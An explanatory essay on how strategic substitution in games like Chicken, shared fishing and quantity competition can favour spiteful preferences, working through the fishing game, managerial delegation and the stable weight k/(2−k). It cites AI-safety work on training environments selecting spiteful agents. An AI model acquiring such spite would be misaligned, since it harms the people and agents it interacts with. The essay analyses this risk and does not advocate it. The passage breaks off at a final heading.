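# Strategic substitution and the selection of spiteful agents

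## What are strategic substitution and spite?

In economics, a game is any situation where what each party gets depends on what the others do. A game has strategic substitution if, when one player does more of an activity, the other gains less by doing more of it. For example, when two people fish the same lake, each extra hour one of them fishes leaves fewer fish for the other to catch in an extra hour. Spite is a preference for other people's losses.

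Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) claim in a footnote to *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that environments with strategic substitution can select for spiteful agents. They were concerned with how developers train AI systems, but the claim comes from earlier economic theory.

### Payoffs, best replies and stability

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare (keep going). The numbers below are material payoffs, meaning what a player actually gets, such as money, food, offspring or training reward. The row player's payoff comes first.

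| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Dare** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best reply is the choice that gets a player the most, given what the other player does. In Chicken, the best reply to a driver who swerves is to dare (4 instead of 3), and the best reply to a driver who dares is to swerve (1 instead of 0). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player would gain by changing alone. Chicken has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each driver simply picks an action. In each, one driver dares and the other swerves.

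There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver dares with probability one half. If one driver dares with probability q, the other averages 4(1 − q) by daring and 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, by swerving. The gain from daring is therefore 1 − 2q. When q is one half, this gain is zero, so neither driver can do better by changing strategy, and each averages 2.

Unlike Nash equilibrium, which is about two players who respond to each other, evolutionary stability is about a population whose members don't have to think at all. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, present it as a thought experiment that goes back to Maynard Smith and Price in 1973. Everyone in a very large population uses the same "resident" strategy, and people meet at random to play. Then a few "mutants" appear who use a different strategy. The resident strategy is evolutionarily stable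 if residents earn more on average than mutants using any other strategy, provided the mutants are rare enough.

Checking this is fairly easy because almost everyone a player meets is a resident. Alger (2022) gives the test in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*. If a mutant earns less against residents than residents earn against each other, it fails to spread. If it earns exactly as much, the resident must earn more than the mutant in the rare meetings with mutants to keep it from spreading.

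The tie-break matters for coin-tossing in Chicken. Every strategy averages 2 against a coin-tosser, so every mutant ties. But against a mutant who always dares, the coin-tosser averages one half, while another such mutant would crash and get 0. In general, against a mutant who dares with probability q, a coin-tosser averages (1 − 2q)²/2 more than another such mutant would, and this difference is positive unless q is one half. So coin-tossing is evolutionarily stable. The two pure equilibria are ruled out because they need one driver who dares and one who swerves, which is impossible in a population where everybody plays the same pure strategy.

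### Substitutes and complements

The gain from daring, 1 − 2q, shrinks as the other driver becomes more likely to dare, which is strategic substitution. It falls from 1 against a driver who never dares to −1 against one who always does. Macé and his co-authors also use the game to illustrate this.

The term "strategic substitutes" comes from research on competition between firms. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) asked how a firm's rivals are affected when it competes more aggressively, say by cutting its price or producing more. The products are strategic substitutes if this lowers the rivals' marginal profitability (roughly, what they would gain from being slightly more aggressive themselves), and strategic complements if it raises it.

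A player who does x while the other does y gets the material payoff w(x, y). The marginal gain from doing more is the derivative ∂w/∂x, and the cross-partial derivative ∂²w/∂x∂y measures how that gain changes with y. Alger calls the strategies substitutes if the cross-partial is negative everywhere, complements if it is positive everywhere, and neutral if it is zero. A game in which the sign changes belongs to none of these classes. In Chicken, where p is one's own probability of daring and q is the other player's, the payoff is 3 − 2q + p(1 − 2q) and the cross-partial is −2, so the strategies are substitutes.

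Much of the theory uses a game with a smoother choice, such as how many hours to fish. The payoff is quadratic:

w(x, y) = x(m + ky − x)

Here m is a positive number that sets the basic return to effort, and k, which Alger keeps between −1 and 1, measures how the other's effort affects that return. The cross-partial is simply k, so efforts are substitutes when k is negative. Alger's fishing example has m = 10 and k = −1/2. A few of the payoffs to the row player look like this:

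| Own effort | Other's effort 3 | Other's effort 4 | Other's effort 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 16.5 | 15 | 13.5 |
| **4** | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| **5** | 17.5 | 15 | 12.5 |

A fisher who goes from 3 hours to 4 gains 1.5 if the other fishes 3 hours, 1 if the other fishes 4, and 0.5 if the other fishes 5. Each extra hour the other fishes reduces this gain by 0.5, which is the value of k. The table also shows that both would be better off fishing 3 hours each than 4, but when both fish 3 hours, each has a reason to fish more.

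A second way to recognise substitutes is by the slope of the best reply. In the quadratic game the marginal payoff is m + ky − 2x. Setting it to zero gives the best reply, x = (m + ky)/2, a straight line with slope k/2. With k = −1/2, a fisher works one hour less when the neighbour works four hours more. Two fishers who care only about their own catch settle at m/(2 − k) = 4 hours each.

The slope and the cross-partial have the same sign in many cases besides this example. At a best reply, the marginal payoff is zero. If y rises a little, x has to move by −(∂²w/∂x∂y)/(∂²w/∂x²) per unit of y to keep it at zero. The denominator is negative at a proper maximum, so x moves in the direction of the cross-partial, down for substitutes and up for complements. In Chicken the best reply also goes down, but in a single jump, from daring for certain when q is below one half to swerving for certain when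 q is above it.

### Harm and incentive are different things

It is tempting to think that substitution just means the players hurt each other. It doesn't. The direct effect of one player's action on the other's payoff is called an externality, and in symbols it is ∂w/∂y. An externality changes how well off the other player is. Substitution changes what the other player has reason to do. All four combinations exist:

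| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative externality** | Fishing a shared lake | An arms race |
| **Positive externality** | Paying for a public good | Teamwork with skills that need each other |

My neighbour's fishing hurts me and makes my own fishing less worthwhile. A rival country's missiles also hurt my country, but they make buying more missiles of our own seem more worthwhile. If someone else pays for a lighthouse, I benefit and have less reason to pay. A good drummer benefits the guitarist and gives the guitarist more reason to practise.

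Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, designed laboratory games for all four combinations of strategic complements or substitutes with positive or negative externalities, because the usual market experiments confound the two factors. Firms' quantity choices are typically substitutes with a negative externality, while their price choices are typically complements with a positive one. A difference in behaviour between quantity and price experiments could therefore come from either factor.

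They also point out that one can turn a positive externality into a negative one, without changing anyone's incentives, by reversing the scale on which both players' actions are measured. In Chicken, for example, each player's action harms the other if we measure daring, but helps the other if we measure swerving. The actions are substitutes in both cases, since the more likely one player is to swerve, the less the other gains from swerving. So the sign of the externality depends partly on how the actions are labelled, but relabelling both players' actions doesn't change the sign of the cross-partial.

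This distinction matters because the literature on spite often describes its results in terms of externalities. For example, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) describes a result about spite as one about players who impose negative externalities on each other. That is harmless in its game, which is the quadratic one with the sign of k reversed. The externality there is kx, which has the same sign as k for any positive effort, so negative externalities and strategic substitution always occur together. In other games one can occur without the other, and the general result that Alger reports depends on substitution.

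### Spite as a number

Economists who model spite usually give an agent a subjective utility, the thing it tries to maximise, of the form

own payoff + α × the other's payoff

The weight α is zero for a selfish agent, positive for an altruist and negative for a spiteful one. An agent with α = −1/2 will give up one unit of its own payoff if doing so reduces the other's payoff by more than two. In Chicken, if the other player dares, such an agent values swerving at 1 − 4/2 = −1 and crashing at 0, so it prefers to crash. Its material payoffs are still 1 for swerving and 0 for crashing.

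This definition is narrower than Macé and colleagues'. They count an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences, which includes vengefulness and hatred of particular groups. A fixed α applies to everyone, all the time. It also concerns the other agent's material payoff, which may not be what that agent wants, particularly if it is spiteful too. The theorems are about this simpler version, so it is the one to start from, but they do not automatically extend to revenge.

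Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019) explain in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* that biologists apply "spite" and "altruism" to the fitness consequences of a behaviour, while economists apply them to the motive behind it. Spite in the biologist's sense is behaviour that harms both the other party and the one who does it. If a negative α scares an opponent into backing down and its holder ends up richer, an economist would still call the holder spiteful, but a biologist would call the behaviour selfish. The claim about strategic substitution makes sense only with the economist's definition, because in a large population whose members meet at random, selection on payoffs cannot favour a trait that leaves its bearers with less than everyone else.

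Spite is also not quite the same as wanting to come out ahead. The two overlap, since an agent that maximises the gap between its own payoff and the other's has α = −1. But an agent with α = −1/2 will accept a deal that brings it 2 and the other 3, because 2 − 1.5 is a gain, while an agent that maximises the gap will refuse it. An agent that cares only about its rank gains nothing from the other's further losses once it is in front, but a spiteful agent does.

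Selfishness and spite are hardest to tell apart in practice when an agent punishes someone. A perfectly selfish agent may harm someone who cheated it in order to deter future cheating. Macé and colleagues do not count that as spite, since the harm is only a means. The two motives should lead to different behavior once there is nothing left to deter, because only a vengeful agent would keep punishing. Macé and colleagues admit that good tests for telling the two apart in an AI system still had to be developed.

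### Selection on preferences

Classic evolutionary game theory cannot explain how spiteful preferences evolve, because its players inherit actions and have no preferences. In the indirect evolutionary approach, players inherit preferences, which determine how they act, and the material payoffs of those actions determine which preferences spread. Alger and Weibull trace the idea to a 1992 paper by Güth and Yaari and the name to a 1998 paper by Güth and Kliemt.

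Suppose a player with weight α meets a player with weight β, and each knows the other's weight. They play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they see it, that is, with their subjective utilities as the payoffs. Call the resulting actions x*(α, β) for the first and x*(β, α) for the second. Selection ignores how pleased either of them is with the outcome. It works on what they materially got, which for the first player is

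f(α, β) = w(x*(α, β), x*(β, α))

Heifetz and colleagues call the game with these payoffs the types game. Its strategies are preferences that nobody chooses, but one can still analyse it like any other game, and use the same test as before, applied to weights instead of actions, to find which α is evolutionarily stable. A selfish player already makes the best reply for its own material payoff, so a spiteful weight can do well in the types game only by changing what the other player does.

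This process does not require genes. Heifetz and colleagues also allow for parents who teach their preferences to their children, people who imitate the successful, and a fixed population in which successful individuals get to play more often. Macé and colleagues apply the scheme to machine learning, treating subjective utility as an AI system's "inner objective", the goal it has acquired, and fitness as the "outer objective" on which training selects.

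The types game does require each pair of preferences to lead to a definite outcome. Heifetz and colleagues assume that every pair has exactly one pure equilibrium, which is true in the quadratic game when k and the weights are in a suitable range. In Chicken, the assumption fails even for two selfish drivers, who have three equilibria. A driver's average payoff is 4, 1 or 2 depending on which they play, so f(0, 0) is undefined until the modeller picks an equilibrium.

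## How can a preference for harming others benefit the one who holds it?

Spite can raise its holder's material payoff only by changing what the opponent does. The holder benefits if it gains more from that change than it loses by departing from its own best reply.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, separate the two parts. A preference has a direct effect on its holder's payoff, through the holder's own action, and an indirect effect, through the opponent's action. Call the holder's action x and a selfish opponent's action y. When the holder's weight α moves slightly away from zero, its material payoff changes at the rate

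(∂w/∂x)(dx/dα) + (∂w/∂y)(dy/dα)

The first product is the direct effect. It is zero at α = 0 because a selfish player is already at its best reply, where ∂w/∂x = 0. The second product, the indirect effect, need not be zero, because the opponent chooses y to suit itself, not the holder. A small bias therefore has almost no direct effect on the holder's w but can still change the opponent's choice enough to matter.

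This argument applies to many biases besides spite. Heifetz and his co-authors prove that in almost every game with smooth choices, and for almost every family of biases (overconfidence, altruism, concern for status), some degree of the bias raises a player's payoff. "Almost every" means that the games and biases for which the indirect effect is exactly zero form a negligible set. The theorem doesn't establish which direction of a bias is beneficial, but if a little altruism helps in some game, a little spite hurts, and vice versa. The result also requires that players be free to adjust their choices a little in both directions. Someone already at the edge of the possible range, like a driver who dares for certain, may not react to a small bias.

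### The fishing game, worked through

Alger's example is the fishing game with m = 10 and k = −1/2, in which two selfish fishers work 4 hours each and get 16 each. Suppose one of them has α = −1/2, and the other, who is still selfish, knows it. The spiteful fisher maximises

x(10 − y/2 − x) − ½ · y(10 − x/2 − y)

Only one term in the second part, +xy/4, contains x. Each hour the spiteful fisher spends on the lake takes y/2 from the neighbour, and the fisher counts half of that harm as a gain, so each hour adds y/4 to the fisher's utility. Setting the marginal utility, 10 − y/2 − 2x + y/4, to zero gives x = 5 − y/8. The neighbour's best reply is still y = 5 − x/4. Both equations hold at x = 140/31 and y = 120/31, or about 4.52 and 3.87 hours.

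| Pair | Efforts | Material payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish and selfish** | 4, 4 | 16, 16 |
| **Spiteful and selfish** | 4.52, 3.87 | 16.02, 14.98 |
| **Spiteful and spiteful** | 4.44, 4.44 | 14.81, 14.81 |
| **Spiteful and a neighbour who stays at 4** | 4.5, 4 | 15.75, 15 |

A rare spiteful fisher in a selfish population almost always meets selfish fishers, so it averages about 16.02 while the residents average about 16. Alger concludes that the residents cannot keep it out. The spiteful fisher gains only 0.025, while the neighbour loses about forty times as much.

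The last row of the table is a control, with the same spiteful fisher but a neighbour who doesn't react. The fisher then works 4.5 hours and gets 15.75, which is less than a selfish fisher would get. So the whole gain from spite comes from the neighbour working less. When the neighbour does react, working 4.52 hours instead of 4 lowers the spiteful fisher's payoff by 0.266, but the neighbour working 0.13 hours less raises it by 0.291.

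With α = −1/2 that is a narrow win. Milder spite does better against a selfish neighbour:

| α | Own effort | Neighbour's effort | Direct cost | Indirect gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−0.01** | 4.01 | 4.00 | 0.0001 | 0.0053 | +0.0052 |
| **−0.1** | 4.11 | 3.97 | 0.0112 | 0.0544 | +0.0432 |
| **−0.2** | 4.21 | 3.95 | 0.0443 | 0.1108 | +0.0665 |
| **−0.5** | 4.52 | 3.87 | 0.2664 | 0.2914 | +0.0250 |
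| **−1** | 5.00 | 3.75 | 1.0000 | 0.6250 | −0.3750 |

The top two rows illustrate the hilltop argument. When the spite is ten times weaker, the indirect gain is about ten times smaller, but the direct loss is about a hundred times smaller. As spite increases, the loss outgrows the gain. Beyond an α of about −0.56, the spiteful fisher would have done better to be selfish, and one who only wants to beat the neighbour (α = −1) does clearly worse than a selfish fisher would.

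When two spiteful fishers meet, each gets 14.81, less than the 14.98 a selfish fisher gets against a spiteful one. A fisher does better being spiteful against a selfish neighbour and selfish against a spiteful one, so the choice between these temperaments is itself a game of Chicken. If these were the only two available, selection would settle on a mixture with about one spiteful fisher in eight. With a whole range of weights to select from, it can settle on a single, milder one.

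### The same spite with complements

If k is instead +1/2 and everything else stays the same, each player's effort makes the other's more productive. Two selfish players work 6.67 hours each and get 44.4 each. A player with α = −1/2 works only 5.81 hours, because each hour it works helps its partner. That makes the partner's effort less productive, so the partner cuts back to 6.45 hours. The spiteful player gets 43.1 and the partner gets 41.6.

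The spiteful player gets more than its partner but is still worse off than a selfish player in its place, who would have got 44.4. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Appendix to The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, make the same point about altruism, where it is even easier to miss. With k = +1/2, an altruist with α = +1/2 works 7.59 hours, which leads a selfish partner to work 6.90. The partner gets 47.6 and the altruist only 44.5. The altruist can still invade, because 44.5 is slightly more than the 44.4 a selfish player would get.

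Their appendix also has an example in which spite benefits its holder even though neither player takes anything from the other. Two players contribute to a public good, and each gets 8√(x + y) − √2 · x², where x is its own contribution and y the other's. Contributions are again substitutes. Two selfish players give 1 each and get 9.90. A player with α = −1/5 gives only 0.83, since its contributions also benefit a partner it wants to harm, and a selfish partner makes up part of the shortfall by giving 1.04. The spiteful player ends up with 9.95 and the partner with 9.41. If the partner had stayed at 1, the spiteful player would have got 9.85. Spite means doing more in the lake example and less here, but in both cases the spiteful player benefits because its opponent moves in the opposite direction.

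### Binding oneself

In economics, the idea that people can gain by making one of their own options worse goes back at least to Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so the buyer gains nothing by claiming that $16,000 is the limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $19,000 would then cost the buyer $24,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet helps the buyer as long as the seller can see it and nobody can undo it.

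Schelling allows for one exception, a seller so enraged that he withholds the house "in sheer spite". He also notes that if both sides commit at once to incompatible positions, there is no sale. Two spiteful fishers have a milder version of this problem.

Four years later, the essay became a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the book's opening chapter, Schelling concludes that it may be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". He had heard that patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate, deliberately or by instinct, a carelessness about their own injuries, which makes them hard to discipline with threats.

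Most of Schelling's devices are external, such as bets, laws and instructions to an agent. The economist Robert Frank looked for similar devices within the person. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that a blush may give away a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but that people who need someone trustworthy will look for a known blusher. His 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* extends this to anger and other emotions. Suppose a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase from someone who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. An owner who cares only about money won't sue, so the thief can safely take the briefcase. But if the thief can see that the owner would be furious enough to sue anyway, the thief does better to leave it alone, and the owner keeps the briefcase without having to go to court.

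According to Collins, in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank argues that emotions are too hard to fake for everyone to simply act furious. If people could copy emotions easily, others would stop taking them as signals, and copying them would gain nothing.

Critics have attacked the game theory behind this. *Emotions as strategic signals* reads Frank as relying on "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that a rational agent can keep to a bargain even when it would gain by breaking it, and treats that idea as refuted. The criticism has force against agents who are supposed to act against their own preferences. It doesn't apply to the spiteful fisher, whose preferences are unusual but who always does what it most wants to do.

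Commitment of this kind need not benefit anyone else. Akdeniz and van Veelen's *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money, here 4 euros, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1 euro. A responder who would rather have nothing than be treated like that gets 2, if the proposer knows this. The commitment only moves money from one player to the other. In the lake example, it also reduces the two fishers' combined payoff, from 32 to 31.

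### Hiring someone with other goals

Business owners can do the same thing deliberately. In the theory of strategic delegation, an owner who wants only profit hires a manager and pays the manager to pursue a different goal. Vickers proposed a model of this in 1985, and two more models followed in 1987.

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), each owner rewards a manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Profit is revenue minus cost, so a manager with weight *a* on profit and 1 − *a* on revenue behaves as if each unit cost only *a* times its actual cost. The owners write the contracts first, and then the managers compete, knowing each other's contracts.

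Suppose that two firms choose how much to produce, that the market price is 150 minus their total output, and that each unit costs 30 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each produces 40 units and each firm earns 1,600. If one owner instead pays the manager for revenue alone, that manager ignores costs and produces 60. The rival, who still maximises profit, cuts back to 30. The first firm now earns 1,800 and the second 900, so the first owner earns more with a manager who does not maximise profit.

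The second owner can do the same. In equilibrium, both owners put a weight of 0.8 on revenue, and each firm produces 48 and earns 1,152. Both owners would gain if they went back to pure profit contracts together, but an owner who went back alone would not.

When firms compete on price, their choices are usually complements, and Fershtman and Judd find that owners instead pay their managers to keep sales low, which raises prices and encourages the rival to raise its prices too. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also finds that delegation pushes quantity competition towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion.

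A manager who values sales is not spiteful, because the contract doesn't mention the rival. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, combine the two ideas. Their managers maximise their own firm's profit plus a weight, the α of the fishing game, times the rival's profit. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half the other's price. Each owner picks a weight of −1/5 if the managers choose quantities and +1/3 if they choose prices. The customers and products are the same in both cases, so whether an owner wants a spiteful or a kindly manager depends only on whether the managers choose quantities or prices.

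In this example the final prices and outputs are also the same in both cases, and each firm earns about 0.469. Without delegation it would have earned 0.48 in quantity competition and 0.444 in price competition. So the spiteful contracts leave both owners poorer and the kindly ones leave both richer, although every owner chose its contract for its own profit. (Fershtman and Judd warn that it may be illegal to reward a manager for a competitor's profits, since that is an obvious way to collude.)

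Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers delegation. In almost every smooth game, someone can gain by sending a representative with preferences somewhat different from their own.

### What has to be true for this to work

For the preference to benefit its holder, opponents have to know about it, or at least respond as if they did. Schelling calls a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. If the spiteful fisher's neighbour doesn't know about the spite and stays at 4 hours, the fisher loses 0.25 instead of gaining 0.025. But opponents can learn how to respond from experience. Fershtman and Judd expect managers to learn each other's true incentives by competing repeatedly, and Heifetz and colleagues note that in important classes of games, players who know very little can reach the equilibrium by adjusting to what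 they see. It is harder to say how well spite survives when others see it poorly or not at all.

The preference also has to be hard to drop. Once the neighbour has settled on 3.87 hours, the spiteful fisher gets 16.02, but it could get 16.26 by turning selfish at the last moment and fishing for the payoff-maximising 4.03 hours. A neighbour who expected that would not have cut its hours. Schelling's house buyer has the same weakness, because the seller might find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. Fershtman and Judd assume that firms rarely rewrite their managers' contracts.

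In evolution, the corresponding threat is a mutant that looks committed but isn't. Akdeniz and van Veelen concede that such a mutant would have an advantage if players could not tell the types apart perfectly. They leave this problem unsolved and argue from behaviour instead: people do reject unfair offers and take revenge, so evolution must have produced some way to sustain commitment. If one accepts their reading of the behaviour, this is a reasonable argument that humans can commit, but it doesn't explain how they do it or show that other kinds of agents can.

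Finally, the opponent has to adapt in its own interest. Schelling remarks that the threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand it. Nor can spite deter someone who fishes 4 hours out of habit. A spiteful neighbour adapts less than a selfish one. With α = −1/2, a neighbour gives up an eighth of an hour for each extra hour the other fishes, while a selfish one gives up a quarter.

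### Is it real spite?

Spite can exist because it benefits its holder and still differ from selfishness, since the holder wants to harm others, not to gain that benefit. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* explains Frank's theory using a similar distinction, between immediate self-interest and ultimate reward, and the example of the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two American families. The Hatfields who massacred some McCoys gained nothing by it and provoked revenge on themselves. A readiness to take revenge may have protected their ancestors, but the killers were not seeking protection.

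As with punishment, the two motives lead to different behaviour when the other side can no longer be influenced. If the neighbour will fish 4 hours whatever happens, a bluffer who only pretended to be spiteful would go back to 4 hours and collect 16. The spiteful fisher still works 4.5 hours and gives up 0.25 to leave the neighbour with 1 less. It prefers this result because 15.75 minus half of 15 is 8.25, while 16 minus half of 16 is only 8. This also meets Macé and colleagues' definition of spite.

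Spite would be less useful if its holder kept it only for its usefulness. The holder would drop it as soon as the neighbour retreated, to collect the 16.26, and a neighbour who knew this would not retreat. Selection can favour the preference for its effects even if the agent doesn't care about those effects, just as an owner who wants profit can employ a manager who wants sales. Schelling's example of a wage negotiation includes both attitudes. Before the negotiation, union officials may stir up their members until the officials could no longer accept less than $2 an hour and keep their jobs. The members' anger is sincere, although the officials are using it to get a better wage.

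## When does strategic substitution select for spite, and how much?

A rare spiteful fisher can do well in a lake full of selfish ones. But as spiteful fishers multiply, they meet each other more often, and the weight α that worked best against selfish neighbours may no longer be best. We therefore want the α that, once everybody has it, does better than any rare alternative. The quadratic game has an exact answer, which economists reached in two steps because the first model left out spite.

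### A model with no room for spite

In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994; final version 1998) asked whether selection on payoffs could favour kindness. Their players get the material payoff x(m + ky − x), as in the fishing game. Each player maximises a weighted average of its own payoff and the other's, with at least half the weight on its own, so α lies between 0 (selfish) and 1 (equal concern for both).

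鵜野's *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a detailed review of the model in Japanese, reports that two altruists who meet earn more than two selfish players who meet. But in a mixed pair, the more altruistic player always earns less than its partner. Altruists can still survive, because a rare selfish mutant spreads only if it earns more than altruists earn with each other, which is harder than earning more than its partner.

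With strategic complements, the mutant fails that test if the altruists have the right weight. Bester and Güth find exactly one stable weight, k/(2 − k), which is 1/3 when k = +1/2. With substitutes, they find that only selfishness is stable. An altruistic fisher works less to spare the neighbour, and the neighbour responds by working more, so the altruist loses fish both from working less and from the neighbour's extra work.

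That second result depends heavily on the model's lower limit of zero for α. With k = −1/2 and m = 10, a player in a selfish population gains about 0.005 for every 0.01 by which its α falls, and this gain continues below zero, so selfishness won because it was the least altruistic preference in the competition.

*Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?* (Bolle 2000) allowed α to be negative, as did Alex Possajennikov the same year. Heifetz and colleagues report that both found k/(2 − k) to be the stable weight for substitutes too, where it is negative. Possajennikov showed that this holds for k from −2 up to 1 and, oddly, for k above 2.

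### Where k/(2 − k) comes from

Start with the actions. A player with weight α, facing one with weight β, maximises

x(m + ky − x) + αy(m + kx − y)

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives its best reply, and the other player's follows in the same way:

x = (m + k(1 + α)y)/2 and y = (m + k(1 + β)x)/2

These are two straight lines, and they cross where

x = m(2 + k(1 + α)) / (4 − k²(1 + α)(1 + β))

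The other player's action is the same with α and β swapped. (Heifetz and colleagues' formula for the actions has a misprint, 1 − α where it should have 1 + α. Their later formulas are right.)

Next comes the material payoff, the thing selection acts on. The first player's best reply implies that m + ky − x equals x − αky, so its payoff is simply x(x − αky). With the actions filled in, that is

f(α, β) = m²(2 + k(1 + α))(2 + k(1 − α) − αk²(1 + β)) / (4 − k²(1 + α)(1 + β))²

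One could differentiate this fraction to find the best α, but there is a quicker way that also explains the answer. Suppose α changes slightly, so that its holder does a little more. Each extra unit of x changes the holder's payoff directly by −αky, which is what the marginal payoff comes to when the holder is maximising its own subjective utility. Each extra unit of x also makes the opponent change y by k(1 + β)/2, the slope of the opponent's best reply, and each unit of y changes the holder's payoff by kx. The whole effect per unit of x is therefore

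−αky + kx · k(1 + β)/2

At the best α this is zero, which requires α = (x/y) · k(1 + β)/2. If the whole population has the same weight, then β = α and x = y, and the condition becomes α = k(1 + α)/2. Solving it gives

α* = k/(2 − k)

So the stable weight equals the slope of the opponent's best reply. In the fishing game with k = −1/2, α* is −0.2, and a neighbour with that weight fishes exactly 0.2 hours less for each extra hour the other fisher works. The two are equal because spite makes a fisher act as though it had foreseen its neighbour's reaction. A selfish fisher who chose first and foresaw that reaction would count two things when adding an hour: the direct marginal payoff and the gain from the neighbour fishing 0.2 hours less. A spiteful fisher doesn't foresee the reaction, but it counts the harm it does to the neighbour as a gain, at a rate of 0.2. When both work the same hours,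 an extra hour by either does the same harm to the other, so this gain equals the one the selfish fisher would foresee.

Against a selfish neighbour, who gives up 0.25 hours instead of 0.2, the best weight would be more negative, about −0.27. Spiteful neighbours react less, so the benefit of being very spiteful shrinks as spite spreads.

To see that −0.2 is stable, let everyone in the lake have it and send in rare invaders with other weights:

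| Invader's α | Invader's effort | Resident's effort | Invader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **+0.2** | 3.72 | 4.26 | 15.45 |
| **0** | 3.95 | 4.21 | 15.58 |
| **−0.1** | 4.06 | 4.19 | 15.614 |
| **−0.2** | 4.17 | 4.17 | 15.625 |
| **−0.3** | 4.27 | 4.15 | 15.614 |
| **−0.5** | 4.49 | 4.10 | 15.53 |
| **−1** | 5.00 | 4.00 | 15.00 |

Every invader does worse than the residents do with each other, but the differences are small, especially when the invader's α is close to −0.2. An invader with α = −0.1 does less than 0.1% worse, so in a real population selection might take very many generations, or rounds of imitation, to remove it.

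The formula also gives the weights in Miller and Pazgal's delegation example, where firm owners chose −1/5 for managers who set quantities and +1/3 for managers who set prices. With rescaled payoffs, the quantity game has k = −1/2 and the price game has k = +1/2. Unlike selection, the owners chose deliberately, but in both cases the weight must earn at least as much against itself as any other weight would earn against it.

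### Spite spreads and everyone gets poorer

In the stable population each fisher works 4.17 hours and gets 15.63, compared with 4 hours and 16 in a selfish population. If the two fishers agreed on the hours that maximise their combined catch, they would each work 3.33 hours and get 16.67.

When everyone is selfish, a slightly spiteful mutant earns more than the rest, so its weight spreads. Once everyone has α = −0.1, they all earn 15.83, and a slightly more spiteful mutant again earns more than they do. This process continues until α reaches −0.2.

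With only two weights to choose from, 0 and −0.2, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if neither had. Against a selfish neighbour, a fisher gets 16.07 with α = −0.2 and 16 with α = 0. Against a spiteful neighbour it gets 15.63 with α = −0.2 and 15.58 with α = 0. Spite is better in both cases. (With −0.5 in place of −0.2, it was a game of Chicken.)

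How much a population loses depends on k. The payoffs below are for m = 10.

| k | α* | All selfish | All at α* | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | −0.33 | 11.11 | 9.38 | 12.50 |
| **−0.5** | −0.20 | 16.00 | 15.63 | 16.67 |
| **−0.2** | −0.09 | 20.66 | 20.63 | 20.83 |
| **+0.5** | +0.33 | 44.44 | 46.88 | 50.00 |

A selfish population falls short of the joint optimum by a fraction (α*)², and the population that selection produces falls short by (k/2)². With k = −1/2, these losses are 4% and 6.25%. Selection always increases the loss for substitutes, while for complements it reduces the loss but never eliminates it.

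Weak substitution produces very little spite or harm. At k = −0.2, selection lowers the population's payoff by less than 0.2%. Even at k = −1, where the two fishers' hours are perfect substitutes in their effect on the price or the catch, agents still care three times as much about their own payoff as about the other's loss. For k between −1 and 0, selection in this game doesn't produce agents that would ruin themselves to hurt somebody else, which is what people who worry about spite usually have in mind.

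A group of spiteful people does not always do worse than a group of selfish ones. In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) studies groups whose members all have the same α, as they might if they shared a moral code, and asks how changing that α affects everyone's payoff. The model does not include evolution. The effect depends on whether the equilibrium is stable, roughly in the sense that a small joint departure from it gives the players a reason to go back. At stable equilibria, more altruism raises everyone's payoff and more spite lowers it. These effects are reversed at equilibria that Milchtaich calls definitely unstable.

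A graph shows this when the players choose a single number, such as hours or output. It plots one player's best reply against the other's action, with a 45-degree line marking the points where both do the same. A symmetric equilibrium is a point where the curve crosses the line. If each player's action harms the other, more altruism makes each want to do less, which lowers the whole best-reply curve. If the curve is flatter than the 45-degree line, the crossing moves down, so both players do less and both benefit. If it is steeper, the crossing moves up, so both do more even though they are more altruistic.

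In Milchtaich's example, two firms produce an identical good at no cost and face a particular curved demand. The game has two symmetric equilibria. A little altruism raises profits at the low-output equilibrium but lowers them at the high-output one, where the best-reply curve is steeper than 45 degrees, so a little spite would raise profits there.

In smooth games where each player chooses a single number, strategic substitution cannot produce the kind of spite that leaves the whole population better off. With substitutes, the best reply slopes down for any α above −1, so its slope is always less than that of the 45-degree line, and the equilibrium is always of the stable kind. When selection favours spite in these games because of strategic substitution, the spite therefore leaves the whole population worse off.

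### Why the sign of the externality doesn't matter

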